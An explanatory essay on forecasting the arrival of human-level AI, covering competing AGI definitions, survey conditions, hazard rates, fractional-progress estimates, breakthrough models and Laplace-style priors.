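# Probability estimates for human-level AI within twenty years, and how to update them

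## What the probability refers to

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI, is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work at least as well as people. John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" for the Dartmouth conference of 1956, whose organisers wanted machines with all of human intelligence. By about 2000, however, people were using the phrase for chess programs and spam filters. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a Chinese article on the term and its present use, some researchers then wanted a name for the original goal, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". The physicist Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in 1997, but almost nobody had noticed.

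Forecasters' probabilities that AGI will exist within a twenty-year span have ranged from under 1% to near certainty. Part of that spread is real disagreement about technology, and part arises because forecasters are estimating the probability of different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, attributes much of the apparent disagreement to definitions, but adds that people who share both definitions and data still differ widely.

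### What a bare number leaves open

A forecast that gives human-level AI a 60% chance within twenty years can't be checked unless we know when the twenty years begin. If the forecast was made in December 2026, it covers the period up to December 2046. Anyone who repeats it in 2030 without its date extends that period to 2050.

Probability estimates also depend on the conditions they assume. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), which surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, told respondents estimating when high-level machine intelligence would arrive to assume that science would continue without major disruption. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI progress, announced that its numbers would from then on assume development as fast as is technically feasible, with no government action to slow it. Its documentation had previously implied that the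 forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, but some of its forecasters had been assuming there would be none.

A condition like this can change an estimate by many percentage points. For example, a forecaster might give a 60% chance if nobody deliberately slows AI down and 20% if somebody does, and put the chance of a slowdown at 30%. The unconditional probability is then 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%. The forecaster could honestly report either 60% or 48%, depending on whether the estimate assumes no slowdown.

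Somebody must also judge whether the event has happened. OpenAI and Microsoft once had a reason to settle the matter, because terms of their agreement depended on the arrival of AGI. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" at the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said that the term was no longer a contractual trigger. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) lists more than a dozen proposed tests, starting with Alan Turing's imitation game, and concludes that none is generally accepted.

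The event is the hardest part to define. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that built it) from when it is widely used in products and when it measurably affects the economy or security. Computer scientists mostly forecast the capability and economists the effects, so a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds other events that some writers on AI risk mean by "timelines", including the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

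### The events that forecasters have defined

Eight definitions account for most of the numbers in current use.

| Event | What has to be true | Does physical work count? |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Yes |
| Full automation of labour (FAOL) | For any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers | Yes |
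| AGI as the LEAP panel uses it | In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercial system beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost | No |
| Transformative AI | AI changes the economy or society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did | Only through its effects |
| Minimal AGI | An artificial agent can handle the cognitive tasks that most people can | No |
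| Automated coder | AI can replace the whole coding staff of a company that is developing AGI | No |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | AI can do all of such a company's AI research, which makes its human researchers unnecessary | No |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | In nearly every kind of cognitive work, AI equals or beats the leading human specialists | No |

The terms high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) come from the AI Impacts surveys. The surveys asked respondents estimating HLMI to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to exclude tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. The 2023 respondents gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 but of FAOL only by 2116, even though the two definitions seem to mean nearly the same thing.

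LEAP, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, is a group of AI experts and skilled forecasters whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. Its definition of AGI, given in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), is in some ways the most careful of the eight. It sets the human standard at 2025 performance, so professionals who improve with AI help do not raise the bar, and it counts the event as having happened when more than half of the panel agree that it has. A system could meet this definition and still be too expensive to count as HLMI, since HLMI has to be cheaper than people and LEAP's AGI may cost five times as much. The post is not fully consistent, because a footnote describes the event as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher bar than the 90th percentile.

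In The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of minimal AGI*, Legg describes a scale that runs from what he calls minimal AGI to full AGI and then to superintelligence. Full AGI would also cover exceptional feats, such as new scientific theories or symphonies, and Legg expects it three to six years after minimal AGI. Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg, uses "AGI" for something much closer to full AGI. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports Hassabis's test, which is to train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity. The two founders could therefore both predict "AGI by 2028" and mean different achievements, which Legg thinks are years apart.

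The last three rows come from the AI Futures Project, which has largely replaced the term AGI with narrower milestones. The project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines each milestone with a thought experiment set in the present day. An automated coder, placed in a present-day company and given 5% of its computing power, would be as productive on its own as the company's human coders would be without any AI. A TED-AI, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, could fully automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States. These tests are precise, but nobody can run them directly, so a judge would have to estimate the answer.

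Another approach replaces the yes-or-no event with a score. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets 100% as the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult and measures AI systems in ten areas taken from the psychology of human intelligence. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with severe gaps in long-term memory. A score can show progress before a system reaches human level, but a forecaster still has to choose which score counts as human-level.

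### Which of these events have happened

Some people think that AGI is already here. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said in September 2026 that it had arrived, and Brockman said much the same about Astra. As AGI Society points out, neither named a definition or a test. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google does give a reason. In an interview with Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, he argues that generality and skill are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general, though barely articulate. On that view, AGI came several years ago. But that definition is of little use to a forecaster who wants to know when machines will be able to do people's work, and all eight events in the table require more.

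Minimal AGI is the hardest definition to judge, but it seems nearly met rather than met. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an agent must work out the goal of unfamiliar environments. It scored 62.7% on the standard test setup and 99.9% on one that preserved its reasoning between steps. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, warns that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. Legg's own test is harder, since a system passes only if teams of people with full access fail to find a weak point after months of searching. Weak points in current systems can be found quickly. Huxiu describes a San Francisco shop managed solely by an AI, which fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave without thinking and lost $62,000 in four months. According to the same article, Astra can do 12-hour tasks alone with a 50% success rate, but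 only 70-minute tasks with an 80% success rate. Most employers would want better than 80%.

The automated coder milestone requires AI to make programmers at the leading companies twenty times as fast. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was making them about twice as fast. The gap had probably narrowed by November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from an outside review of Anthropic that AI had sped up the company's overall rate of progress by a factor of 1.7, which takes much more than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. The superhuman AI researcher milestone had not yet been reached, but they all thought it would probably be reached in 2027 if nobody substantially slowed development on purpose, and they gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman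 AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

LEAP's own judges were still forecasting its AGI as a future event in April and May 2026, so in their view it had not arrived. HLMI is clearly unmet, because "every task" includes plumbing and nursing, and one task that machines can't do is enough to rule it out. FAOL covers the same manual occupations and is no nearer. Transformative AI is even further off if judged by its economic effects. Huxiu cites a European Central Bank survey in which the companies that used AI most heavily were more likely than others to be adding staff, and that is not a change on the scale of the industrial revolution.

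### Probability for an event that happens once

A 60% probability of AGI within twenty years is a *subjective probability*, a measure of how strongly someone believes that AGI will arrive by then. It can't be a frequency over repeated trials, because AGI will arrive once or never. One way to interpret it is as a bet, where a person who holds 60% should consider 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if AGI arrives in time. Two people who have different information, or who interpret the same information differently, can hold different subjective probabilities without either having made an arithmetic error.

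Such probabilities can still be checked by scoring many of them together. A forecaster is *calibrated* if about 60% of the claims they gave a 60% chance turn out true, and likewise at every other level. A single outcome is weak evidence of calibration, since things with a 60% chance fail to happen four times in ten. But nobody has a large set of settled forecasts about AGI, and a good record elsewhere may not carry over. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' forecasts against eighteen months of AI progress. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated it more than AI experts had.

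### One curve, many numbers

A complete forecast gives a probability for every date. It is most naturally written as a *cumulative distribution*, a curve that shows the chance that the event has happened by each year. The curve never falls, but it need not reach 100%, because the event may never happen. In August 2026, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project gave two points on such a curve, with a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. A forecaster in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave about a 6% chance of "powerful AI" by early 2027 and more than 50% within ten years. A reader who saw only one of those two numbers could take the forecaster for a sceptic or an enthusiast, depending on which one it was.

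Surveys build their probability curves from a few points per respondent. AI Impacts asked each respondent for three year-probability pairs, fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's answers, and averaged the curves.

The *median year* is the year in which the curve crosses 50%. It is the most quoted figure in the field, but forecasters with very different curves can share it. For example, two forecasters in December 2026, Alice and Bob, might both name 2046. Alice thinks the event has the same chance of happening in each year, provided it has not happened already. Bob's forecast is a bell curve centred on 2046 with a standard deviation of five years.

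| | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 29% | 50% | 65% |
| Bob | 2% | 50% | 98% |

For anyone planning for the next decade, the two forecasts have almost nothing in common. Real forecasts can be more lopsided than either. In December 2025, Eli Lifland gave the automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. His 10% and 50% dates are five years apart, while more than fifty years separate his 50% and 90% dates.

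Conditional medians are easy to misread. LEAP's median expert gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, so the overall chance by 2050 is roughly 40%.

### Why "twenty years away" can stay true

Alice's opinion is easiest to state as a *hazard rate*, the chance that the event happens in the next year given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate is a constant *h*, the chance that the event does not happen within *n* years is (1 − *h*)ⁿ, and the chance that it does is 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ. With *h* at 3.4% and *n* at 20, the chance that it happens is 1 − 0.966²⁰, or 50%.

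If ten years pass with no AGI, Alice's hazard rate is still 3.4%, so the chance within the *next* twenty years is still 50%, and the median year has moved from 2046 to 2056. The same holds in every later year until AGI arrives. Critics have long made fun of AI researchers for saying in each decade that success is about twenty years off. Sarma and colleagues describe a "moving horizon" bias, in which forecasters place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead whenever they are asked, but caution that the evidence comes from a small dataset. The habit may well be a bias, but it is not a contradiction, because someone with a constant hazard rate should keep giving the same number of years.

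A consistent rate can still be wrong. Someone who had held to 3.4% a year since the Dartmouth conference would have given only about a 9% chance to seventy years without AGI. Few forecasters believe the rate is constant, either. Halstead's two numbers imply a rate of about 24% a year up to January 2030 and about 13% a year for the five years after that, which fits the view that current methods will either succeed soon or run into an obstacle. Bob's rate rises instead, from almost nothing in 2027 to about 16% in the year after December 2046. If AGI hasn't arrived by December 2046, Alice's estimate will still be twenty years, while Bob's, if he still trusts his curve, will be about three and a half.

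The end date of a probability "within twenty years" depends on when the forecast is made, whereas a probability "by 2028" has a fixed end date and covers less time as that date approaches. Legg's forecast is the best-known example of a fixed date. The AI Futures Project notes that he has given human-level AGI a 50% chance by 2028 ever since 2001. In 2008 that was a twenty-year probability, and by December 2026 it covered little more than the next two years. A forecaster who learns only that the event has not happened yet must move the median later. Legg may have kept his median because he saw enough progress to offset the delay, or his definition of human-level AGI may have become easier to meet. In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, Marcus argues that Legg's more recent wording, "better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks", sets a much lower bar than the one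 the two of them had discussed in public a year earlier.

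## Distance measured in technology and distance measured in years

People who call human-level AI "far away" may be referring to its *technological distance*, which is how much people still have to discover, build or scale up, or to its *calendar distance*, which is the number of years until it arrives. A technology that needs twenty more discoveries could be ten years away if researchers make two a year, while a technology that needs only one could take a century.

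A short step in logic once took a very long time. McCarthy points out in *AI will be simple* that Leibniz invented binary numbers but not the propositional calculus, the elementary logic of "and", "or" and "not", which George Boole found about 150 years later. Boole missed the predicate calculus, which adds "all" and "some". McCarthy says that if AI takes 200 years, the hardest part of the eventual textbook to write will be the explanation of why nobody thought of it sooner.

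Speed connects the two distances. If *D* is the technological distance and *v*(*t*) is the speed at which researchers cover it at time *t*, then AGI arrives at the first time *T* for which

∫₀ᵀ *v*(*t*) d*t* = *D*

Human-level AI arrives when total progress equals the technological distance to it. At a constant speed *v*, covering a distance *D* takes time *T* = *D*/*v*. An estimate of *D* alone therefore gives no date, and *D* and *v* have to measure technology in the same unit. Finding a usable unit has been the hard part.

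### Einsteins and Manhattan Projects

McCarthy measured the distance to a thinking machine in people and money. In a *New York Times* obituary of McCarthy, Markoff (2011) reports him saying that it would require "1.8 Einsteins" and a tenth of the resources the Manhattan Project had used. Guillén Torres, in *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, dates the remark to 1978 and gives a longer list of 1.7 Einsteins, two Maxwells, five Faradays and three-tenths of the Manhattan Project's budget. Both versions are second-hand, and the decimals are presumably a joke, but the choice of units has a serious point, which is that a government can decide to provide the funding but can't decide when a scientist like Einstein will appear.

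McCarthy was more careful in his own writing. In a memorandum, *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, 1975), he wrote that nobody understood intelligence well enough to define a development programme likely to produce it by a particular date. He compared the task to designing an artificial animal in DNA that would have specified properties and breed true. Johnson (1984), in *The State of the Art*, reports him saying that perhaps "all we lack is one Einstein", but also that AI might be like genetics, where about a century separated Mendel's peas from the double helix. In his lecture slides, McCarthy (2004) answered the question of when human-level AI will come with "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years."

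That range follows from what McCarthy believed, though it looks useless as a forecast. According to Nilsson's *John McCarthy* (2012), he thought that AI still needed many discoveries, and that people understood their own mental processes "only slightly better than a fish understands swimming". Someone who thinks the missing pieces are ideas, and has no theory of how often such ideas occur, cannot estimate how many years they will take.

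As of late 2026, the funding part of McCarthy's requirement is long out of date. The largest AI companies each spend more in a year than the whole Manhattan Project cost, adjusted for inflation. Nobody can say how many Einsteins the field has used or still needs, because the unit has no meaning until the work is finished.

### The fraction already covered

The economist Robin Hanson, a former AI researcher, tried to get around this by asking about distance and speed together. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he describes asking people in 2012 who had spent twenty years in an AI field how far it had come in that time, as a fraction of the distance from where it began to human-level ability. His own answer for probability-related work was 5–10%, with no noticeable acceleration, and the colleagues he asked at a conference roughly agreed. If twenty years cover 5% of the distance, the whole distance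 takes 20 ÷ 0.05 = 400 years, of which 380 remain. At 10%, it takes 200 years, of which 180 remain.

Hanson kept collecting answers until 2017. He asked how much progress there had been in each field as people defined it twenty years earlier, because a field defined in hindsight will naturally be one that did well. The dates in the last column come from applying his division to some of the answers.

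| Expert and field | Year asked | Share covered in 20 years | Human level at constant pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell, analogical reasoning | 2012 | 5% | 2392 |
| Murray Shanahan, knowledge representation | 2012 | 10% | 2192 |
| Claire Cardie, natural language processing | 2013 | 20% | 2093 |
| Aaron Dollar, robotic grasping | 2014 | under 1% | after 3990 |
| Henry Kautz, language | 2016 | 10% | 2196 |

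Some fields had already reached human level. Boi Faltings said that constraint satisfaction, which solves problems such as timetabling, had passed it twenty years earlier.

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applied the same division to Hanson's sample and to AI Impacts' own 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers. Answers from Hanson's roughly fifteen experts implied a median of 372 years from 2020 to human-level AI, while those from the 2016 respondents implied 36. Part of the gap comes from experience. Respondents with less than ten years in their field implied 24 years, those with at least ten implied 86, and the eight with at least twenty implied 142. Newcomers may overrate the progress they have seen, or they may have arrived just as progress sped up, and 67% of respondents thought it was accelerating. The answers were also hard to reconcile with each other,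 since people who answered for machine learning as a whole implied human-level AI twelve years sooner than people who answered for one part of it.

The percentage of the distance covered doesn't show how much technology each percentage point requires. The computing power available to AI researchers grew about a thousandfold in the twenty years before Hanson first asked. If that growth covered 5% of the distance, another 372 years at the same rate would multiply computing power by about 10⁵⁶, which no physical machine could supply. Evolution produced human intelligence with far less computation. This suggests that later percentage points come faster than early ones, unless progress is limited by ideas rather than computing power.

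Even modest acceleration greatly shortens the time remaining. If the speed grows at a rate *g*, so that *v*(*t*) = *v*₀e^(*gt*), the time to cover the remaining distance *D* is *T* = ln(1 + *gD*/*v*₀)/*g*. On Hanson's lower figure, 95% of the way is left and the starting speed is 0.25 percentage points a year. The rest would take 380 years at constant speed, 48 years if the speed doubled every ten years, and 29 years if it doubled every five.

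Some of the individual estimates have proved much more accurate than others. Language models in 2026 translate, summarise and answer questions at least as well as most people, more than sixty years before the date that Cardie's answer implies. They also solve most of the letter-string puzzles (if *abc* becomes *abd*, what does *ijk* become?) that Mitchell's field studied early on. Robot hands have improved too but are still much clumsier than human hands. Hanson's experts may have described the twenty years of progress they had seen quite accurately, but the extrapolation still failed where the pace of progress changed.

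Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI score is based on tests rather than an expert's impression, and it allows the same calculation with newer data. The score rose from 27% for GPT-4 to 57% for GPT-5 in twenty-nine months. At that pace, the remaining 43 points would take about three and a half years, until early 2029. But some of those points are for long-term memory, where progress had been poor, so there is little reason to expect them to come as quickly as the others.

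### Lists of unsolved problems

A list of what machines can't yet do at least shows what the remaining distance consists of. The proposal for the Dartmouth conference contained one of the first such lists, with seven topics that included the use of language, networks of artificial neurons, self-improvement, abstraction and creativity. Its organisers expected a significant advance on some of them in a single summer. The agency Dejan reviewed the seven topics in September 2026 and still counted self-improvement as incomplete, because no machine designs its own successor. It also counted abstraction as incomplete, because models that learn from raw physical scenes still break down in published tests. An agency's blog is not strong evidence, but neither judgement is surprising.

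In his 2004 slides for the lecture *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI*, McCarthy again listed the tasks that remained whatever method people used, this time as about ten requirements. A human-level system should know everyday facts about the world, understand that other agents have goals and fears, absorb new information without a redesign, and reason about vague things such as the welfare of a chicken. It should also handle counterfactuals ("if another car had come over the hill when you passed…"), combine quick reactions with deliberate ones, as a person does when finding keys in a pocket, and revise its own concepts from experience without human help.

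By late 2026, language models had met most of the knowledge and reasoning requirements. The keys in the pocket are still a problem for robots, and a system that revises its own concepts from experience needs better long-term memory than current models have. Lists from the 2020s tend to focus on the remaining requirements, such as continual learning, learning from few examples, and reliability. Astra's results on long tasks show that reliability is still a serious gap.

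A list of unsolved problems doesn't show how they depend on each other. McCarthy expected researchers to work through his requirements with formal logic, more or less one at a time, but training very large neural networks on text dealt with several of them together. Ten unsolved problems may therefore take two breakthroughs to solve, or thirty. In the slides, McCarthy also asks whether bigger neural nets would be enough and answers "No". That now looks half right. Size did far more than he thought it would, but progress also took new ideas, including the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models.

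Lists also can't include problems that nobody has noticed yet, which was the software engineer Steve Newman's main worry.

### A speedboat on the Pacific

In *AI is Racing Forward*, Newman (2024) thought that progress was astonishingly fast and that AGI was still not near. He compared this to a speedboat crossing the Pacific. He was responding to a debate in which one side concluded from rapid progress that AGI was near, while the other said that AGI was far off because progress was stalling.

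His evidence for how far the technology still had to go was a set of tasks that nobody at the time would think of giving to an AI: running a class of eight-year-olds, writing a tightly plotted novel, sorting out an underperforming team, planning a marketing campaign, and reminiscing with an old friend. He argued that people test AI on tasks with little context and clear right answers, which are also the easiest to train it on, so the scores are high partly because of what the tests omit. He imagined a robot that wins Olympic gold in skiing, gymnastics and swimming and seems ready to win every other event, although it has never competed directly against an opponent or played in a team.

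A reader replied that AI could not do several of these tasks because it lacked access, not intelligence. An AI with a team's emails and chat history might diagnose the team's problems rather well, and one with years of messages and photographs could reminisce. This is a fair objection to the examples, but it does less damage to the argument, which depends only on some difficulties appearing when a system first attempts a new kind of work.

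The two years since then have given some support to both of them. AI has made a lot of progress, and companies now give AI agents long, open-ended jobs that would have made no sense in 2024. But an AI also ran a San Francisco shop at a loss, which is the kind of result Newman would have expected, since passing a business exam doesn't require keeping a business solvent. Newman didn't estimate how far away human-level AI is, however, so a reader who agrees with the whole argument still may not know whether to plan for five years or fifty.

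### Five missing breakthroughs

Suppose that AGI needs five more breakthroughs, and that they arrive at random at an average rate of one every five years. In twenty years, the average number is then four. The actual number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for events that happen independently at a steady average rate, in which the chance of exactly *k* events when the average is *m* is e^(−*m*)*m*ᵏ/*k*!. The chance of getting at least five is one minus the chance of getting four or fewer:

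1 − e⁻⁴(1 + 4 + 4²/2 + 4³/6 + 4⁴/24) = 1 − 0.63 = 37%

If researchers work twice as fast, the average number of breakthroughs in twenty years rises to eight, and the same calculation gives a 90% probability of reaching human-level AI in that time. The technological distance is still five breakthroughs, but the average wait falls from 25 years to 12.5.

| Breakthroughs still missing | One every 10 years | One every 5 years | Two every 5 years |
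|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 98% | over 99% |
| 5 | 5% | 37% | 90% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 0.8% | 28% |

The table gives twenty-year probabilities. Two reasonable people who agree about which breakthroughs are missing could still reach 5% and 90% because they expect different rates of progress. They could also agree about the rate but disagree about which breakthroughs are missing. A forecaster who is confident of one breakthrough every five years, but thinks that one, five and ten missing breakthroughs are equally likely, should average the middle column, which gives 45%.

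The model makes simplifications that affect its forecast. It allows no time for engineering after a breakthrough. It also assumes that researchers move on to whatever is still unsolved. If five separate groups instead each stick to one problem, and each problem takes 25 years on average, the field still starts out at one breakthrough every five years. But the pace drops as groups finish, and the chance that all five succeed within twenty years is only 5%. "Breakthrough" also has no agreed size, so the decision to count five of them largely determines the forecast.

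### Whether anyone can see the distance

The calculation assumes that somebody can reasonably guess the number of missing pieces. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, denies this in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He argues that people who say a technology is fifty years away are usually reporting that they don't see how to build it, which feels the same whether it is fifty years away or two. To know that AGI is decades off, they would have to know which pieces are missing and how hard each one is, and they are unlikely to know that until AGI is almost built.

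Yudkowsky gives two examples. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he ran the first one. Yudkowsky argues that outsiders should expect to predict even less accurately, because a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people know, and most of the field knows less.

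The Wright story comes from Wright himself. *Great Aviation Quotes* traces it to a speech in Paris on 5 November 1908, when he accepted a gold medal from the Aéro-Club de France and admitted that he had told Orville in 1901 that "men would not fly for 50 years". He added that the experience had put him off prediction altogether. He was recalling the remark seven years later, as a joke at his own expense. He may well have said it, but it sounds more like discouragement over his gliders' poor performance than a considered forecast.

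The Fermi story is weaker evidence. Yudkowsky gives no source for the 90%. He also believes Fermi said a year later that net power from fission was fifty years away, if it was possible at all, but he admits he has lost the citation. Even if Fermi did give the 90% figure, he left a 10% chance that a chain reaction was possible, so the outcome doesn't show that he was badly calibrated.

A larger problem is that these cases are famous because the predictions were so wrong. Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation* prints Wright's remark alongside Lord Kelvin's view that heavier-than-air flying machines were impossible and a *New York Times* editorial that allowed one to ten million years. Such lists leave out people who said "fifty years" and were right. Yudkowsky concedes that some people said powered flight was decades away when it was. AI's own record also includes predictions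 that erred in the other direction, by expecting success too early. A commenter in MetaFilter's 2017 discussion of *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* objected that AI had been "ten years away" for longer than the commenter had been alive, and McCarthy's Stanford laboratory set out in the 1960s to build a working artificial intelligence within a decade. Two anecdotes can show that experts sometimes fail to see an invention coming, but not how often.

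One reply to the essay is that the distance does look the same until the end, but that nothing has gone wrong. If the hazard rate is constant, as when rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a one, the expected wait never changes. So Wright's "fifty years" could have been a sensible average for an event that happened to come early.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson agrees with Yudkowsky that nobody has a good sense of how much research remains, but he reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He argues that if progress comes in many small steps and we don't know where we are along the way, we have little reason to think we are five years from the end rather than, say, halfway. They disagree about how lumpy progress is. If one or two insights could supply most of what is missing, then AGI could plausibly arrive soon, since we don't know how far away those insights are,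 but if it requires thousands of modest improvements, researchers should notice the gap closing.

Current AI looks more like the second case than flight or fission did. The heads of leading laboratories have publicly predicted AGI within a few years, so if it does come by 2030, they will not have thought it was fifty years off. But Yudkowsky also expected people to keep disagreeing until the very end, however impressive the systems became, and the dispute over whether AGI has already arrived supports that prediction.

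### When AI speeds up the research

In the calculation so far, research speed doesn't depend on how much progress has been made, but AI that helps with AI research would speed up later work. Suppose each of the five breakthroughs makes later research 50% faster because the better systems take over more of the work. The first still takes five years on average, the second 3.3, and the last about one. All five breakthroughs are still needed, but the average total falls from 25 years to 13, and the probability of making them all within twenty years rises from 37% to 86%.

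Some speed-up is already under way, and Lifland and colleagues estimate it at a factor of 1.7 for Anthropic. If that factor applied to all five breakthroughs from the start, the twenty-year probability would be 81%. That assumption is very uncertain, because the estimate concerns the kind of progress the company is already making, and nobody has measured how much AI helps in finding new ideas. Newman doubted in 2024 that AI could take over its own development without further human breakthroughs, because the job requires creativity and broad competence that AI lacked. If he is right, the first breakthroughs on the list will have to come at roughly the old speed.

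The slowest breakthrough also limits the gain. If AI made four of the five breakthroughs ten times as fast but did not speed up the fifth, the average total would be seven years, with five of them spent on the fifth.

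## Estimates from the history of technology

Forecasters who don't trust anyone's list of missing breakthroughs can take the *outside view* instead, estimating from the record of comparable cases without a model of how AI works. Most of the difficulty lies in deciding which cases to count. The crudest version counts only the two changes in history that match the scale of transformative AI, the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Two in about 10,000 years is one every 5,000 years, which implies a 0.4% chance of another in any twenty-year period. But technology changes much faster now than it did 10,000 years ago, so the chance per year is probably higher today.

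### At least 10% within twenty years

In May 2016, the foundation Open Philanthropy was about to make the risks of advanced AI one of its priorities. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the foundation's chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more.

Karnofsky was fairly confident that a maximally thorough investigation would arrive at a probability of 10% or more, and highly confident that it would arrive at 1% or more. Reporting an uncertain estimate this way is useful because it lets readers see how far he thought new arguments might change it.

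He first looked at surveys, the best of which implied a 10% chance that by 2024 (the median answer) or 2034 (the mean), AI could do most human professions as well as a typical person. He gave it little weight because the respondents had probably answered without much thought. Their dates might have been too early if they were unusually enthusiastic about AI, or too late if they had overlooked how fast money and people were entering the field. Hardware trends didn't help much either, because they could suggest when an affordable computer would match the brain's processing power but not what anyone would be able to do with it.

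He relied more on long conversations with three young researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, about recent progress and the technical problems that remained. His 10% is therefore mostly an inside view, and he used the two revolutions only to show that such a transition would have precedents. He acknowledged that the three were friends and not a representative sample. Most of the conversations were also undocumented, so he didn't expect his post to convince many readers. Open Philanthropy itself later described the view as "very contentious".

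### Laplace's rule of succession

Five years later, Tom Davidson, a researcher at the same foundation, published *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), an estimate whose steps anyone can check. Davidson imagines a person who went into isolation in 1956. Each year this person learns how much time, research and computing power people have put into AI, and that AGI has not arrived, but nothing about what AI can do. Davidson asks what probability this person should give to AGI by 2036, a year he chose to allow a comparison with Karnofsky's estimate. But his event is harder to achieve. His AGI must do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost, whereas transformative AI could change the world without matching people at everything.

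The starting point is a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for calculating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. If it has risen on each of *N* days, and we know nothing else about the universe, that chance is (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2). Applying the rule to AGI means counting each year without it as a failed trial.

Suppose every year has the same unknown chance *p* of producing AGI, and every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is initially equally likely. The chance that *n* years pass without AGI is the average of (1 − *p*)ⁿ over all those values, which is 1/(*n* + 1). After *n* years without AGI, the chance that the next year also passes without it is the chance for *n* + 1 years divided by the chance for *n* years, which is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The chance that AGI arrives in that next year is therefore 1/(*n* + 2).

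By the end of 2020, researchers had failed to build AGI for 64 years, so the rule gives a 1/66 chance that they succeed in 2021. The chance that they fail in all sixteen years from 2021 through 2036 is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81, or about 80%. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is therefore about 20%.

In 1956, the same rule would have given an absurd 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten years. If a trial is a month instead of a year, the ten-year figure rises to 99%, although nothing about AI has changed. Laplace's rule assumes no prior knowledge, but anyone in 1956 could have known that very ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. Because the rule starts out far too optimistic, its estimate is still too optimistic after 64 failures.

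### A lower starting point

Davidson keeps the constant unknown chance but gives small values of *p* more weight at the start. The main input is the *first-trial probability*, the chance that the first year of serious effort succeeds. If this is 1/*m*, and the weight on each value of *p* is proportional to (1 − *p*)^(*m* − 2), the chance that *n* years pass without AGI is (*m* − 1)/(*m* + *n* − 1). The same division as before gives the chance of success in the next year:

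1/(*m* + *n*)

Each year of failure adds one to the denominator. Over the next *k* years, the terms cancel again and the chance of success is

*k*/(*m* + *n* + *k* − 1)

Setting *m* to 2 gives Laplace's rule. Davidson's preferred value is 300, which means a 50% chance of success within the first 299 years. After 70 years without success, counting through the end of 2026, the probability of success in the next twenty years is 20/(300 + 70 + 19) = 20/389, or about 5%.

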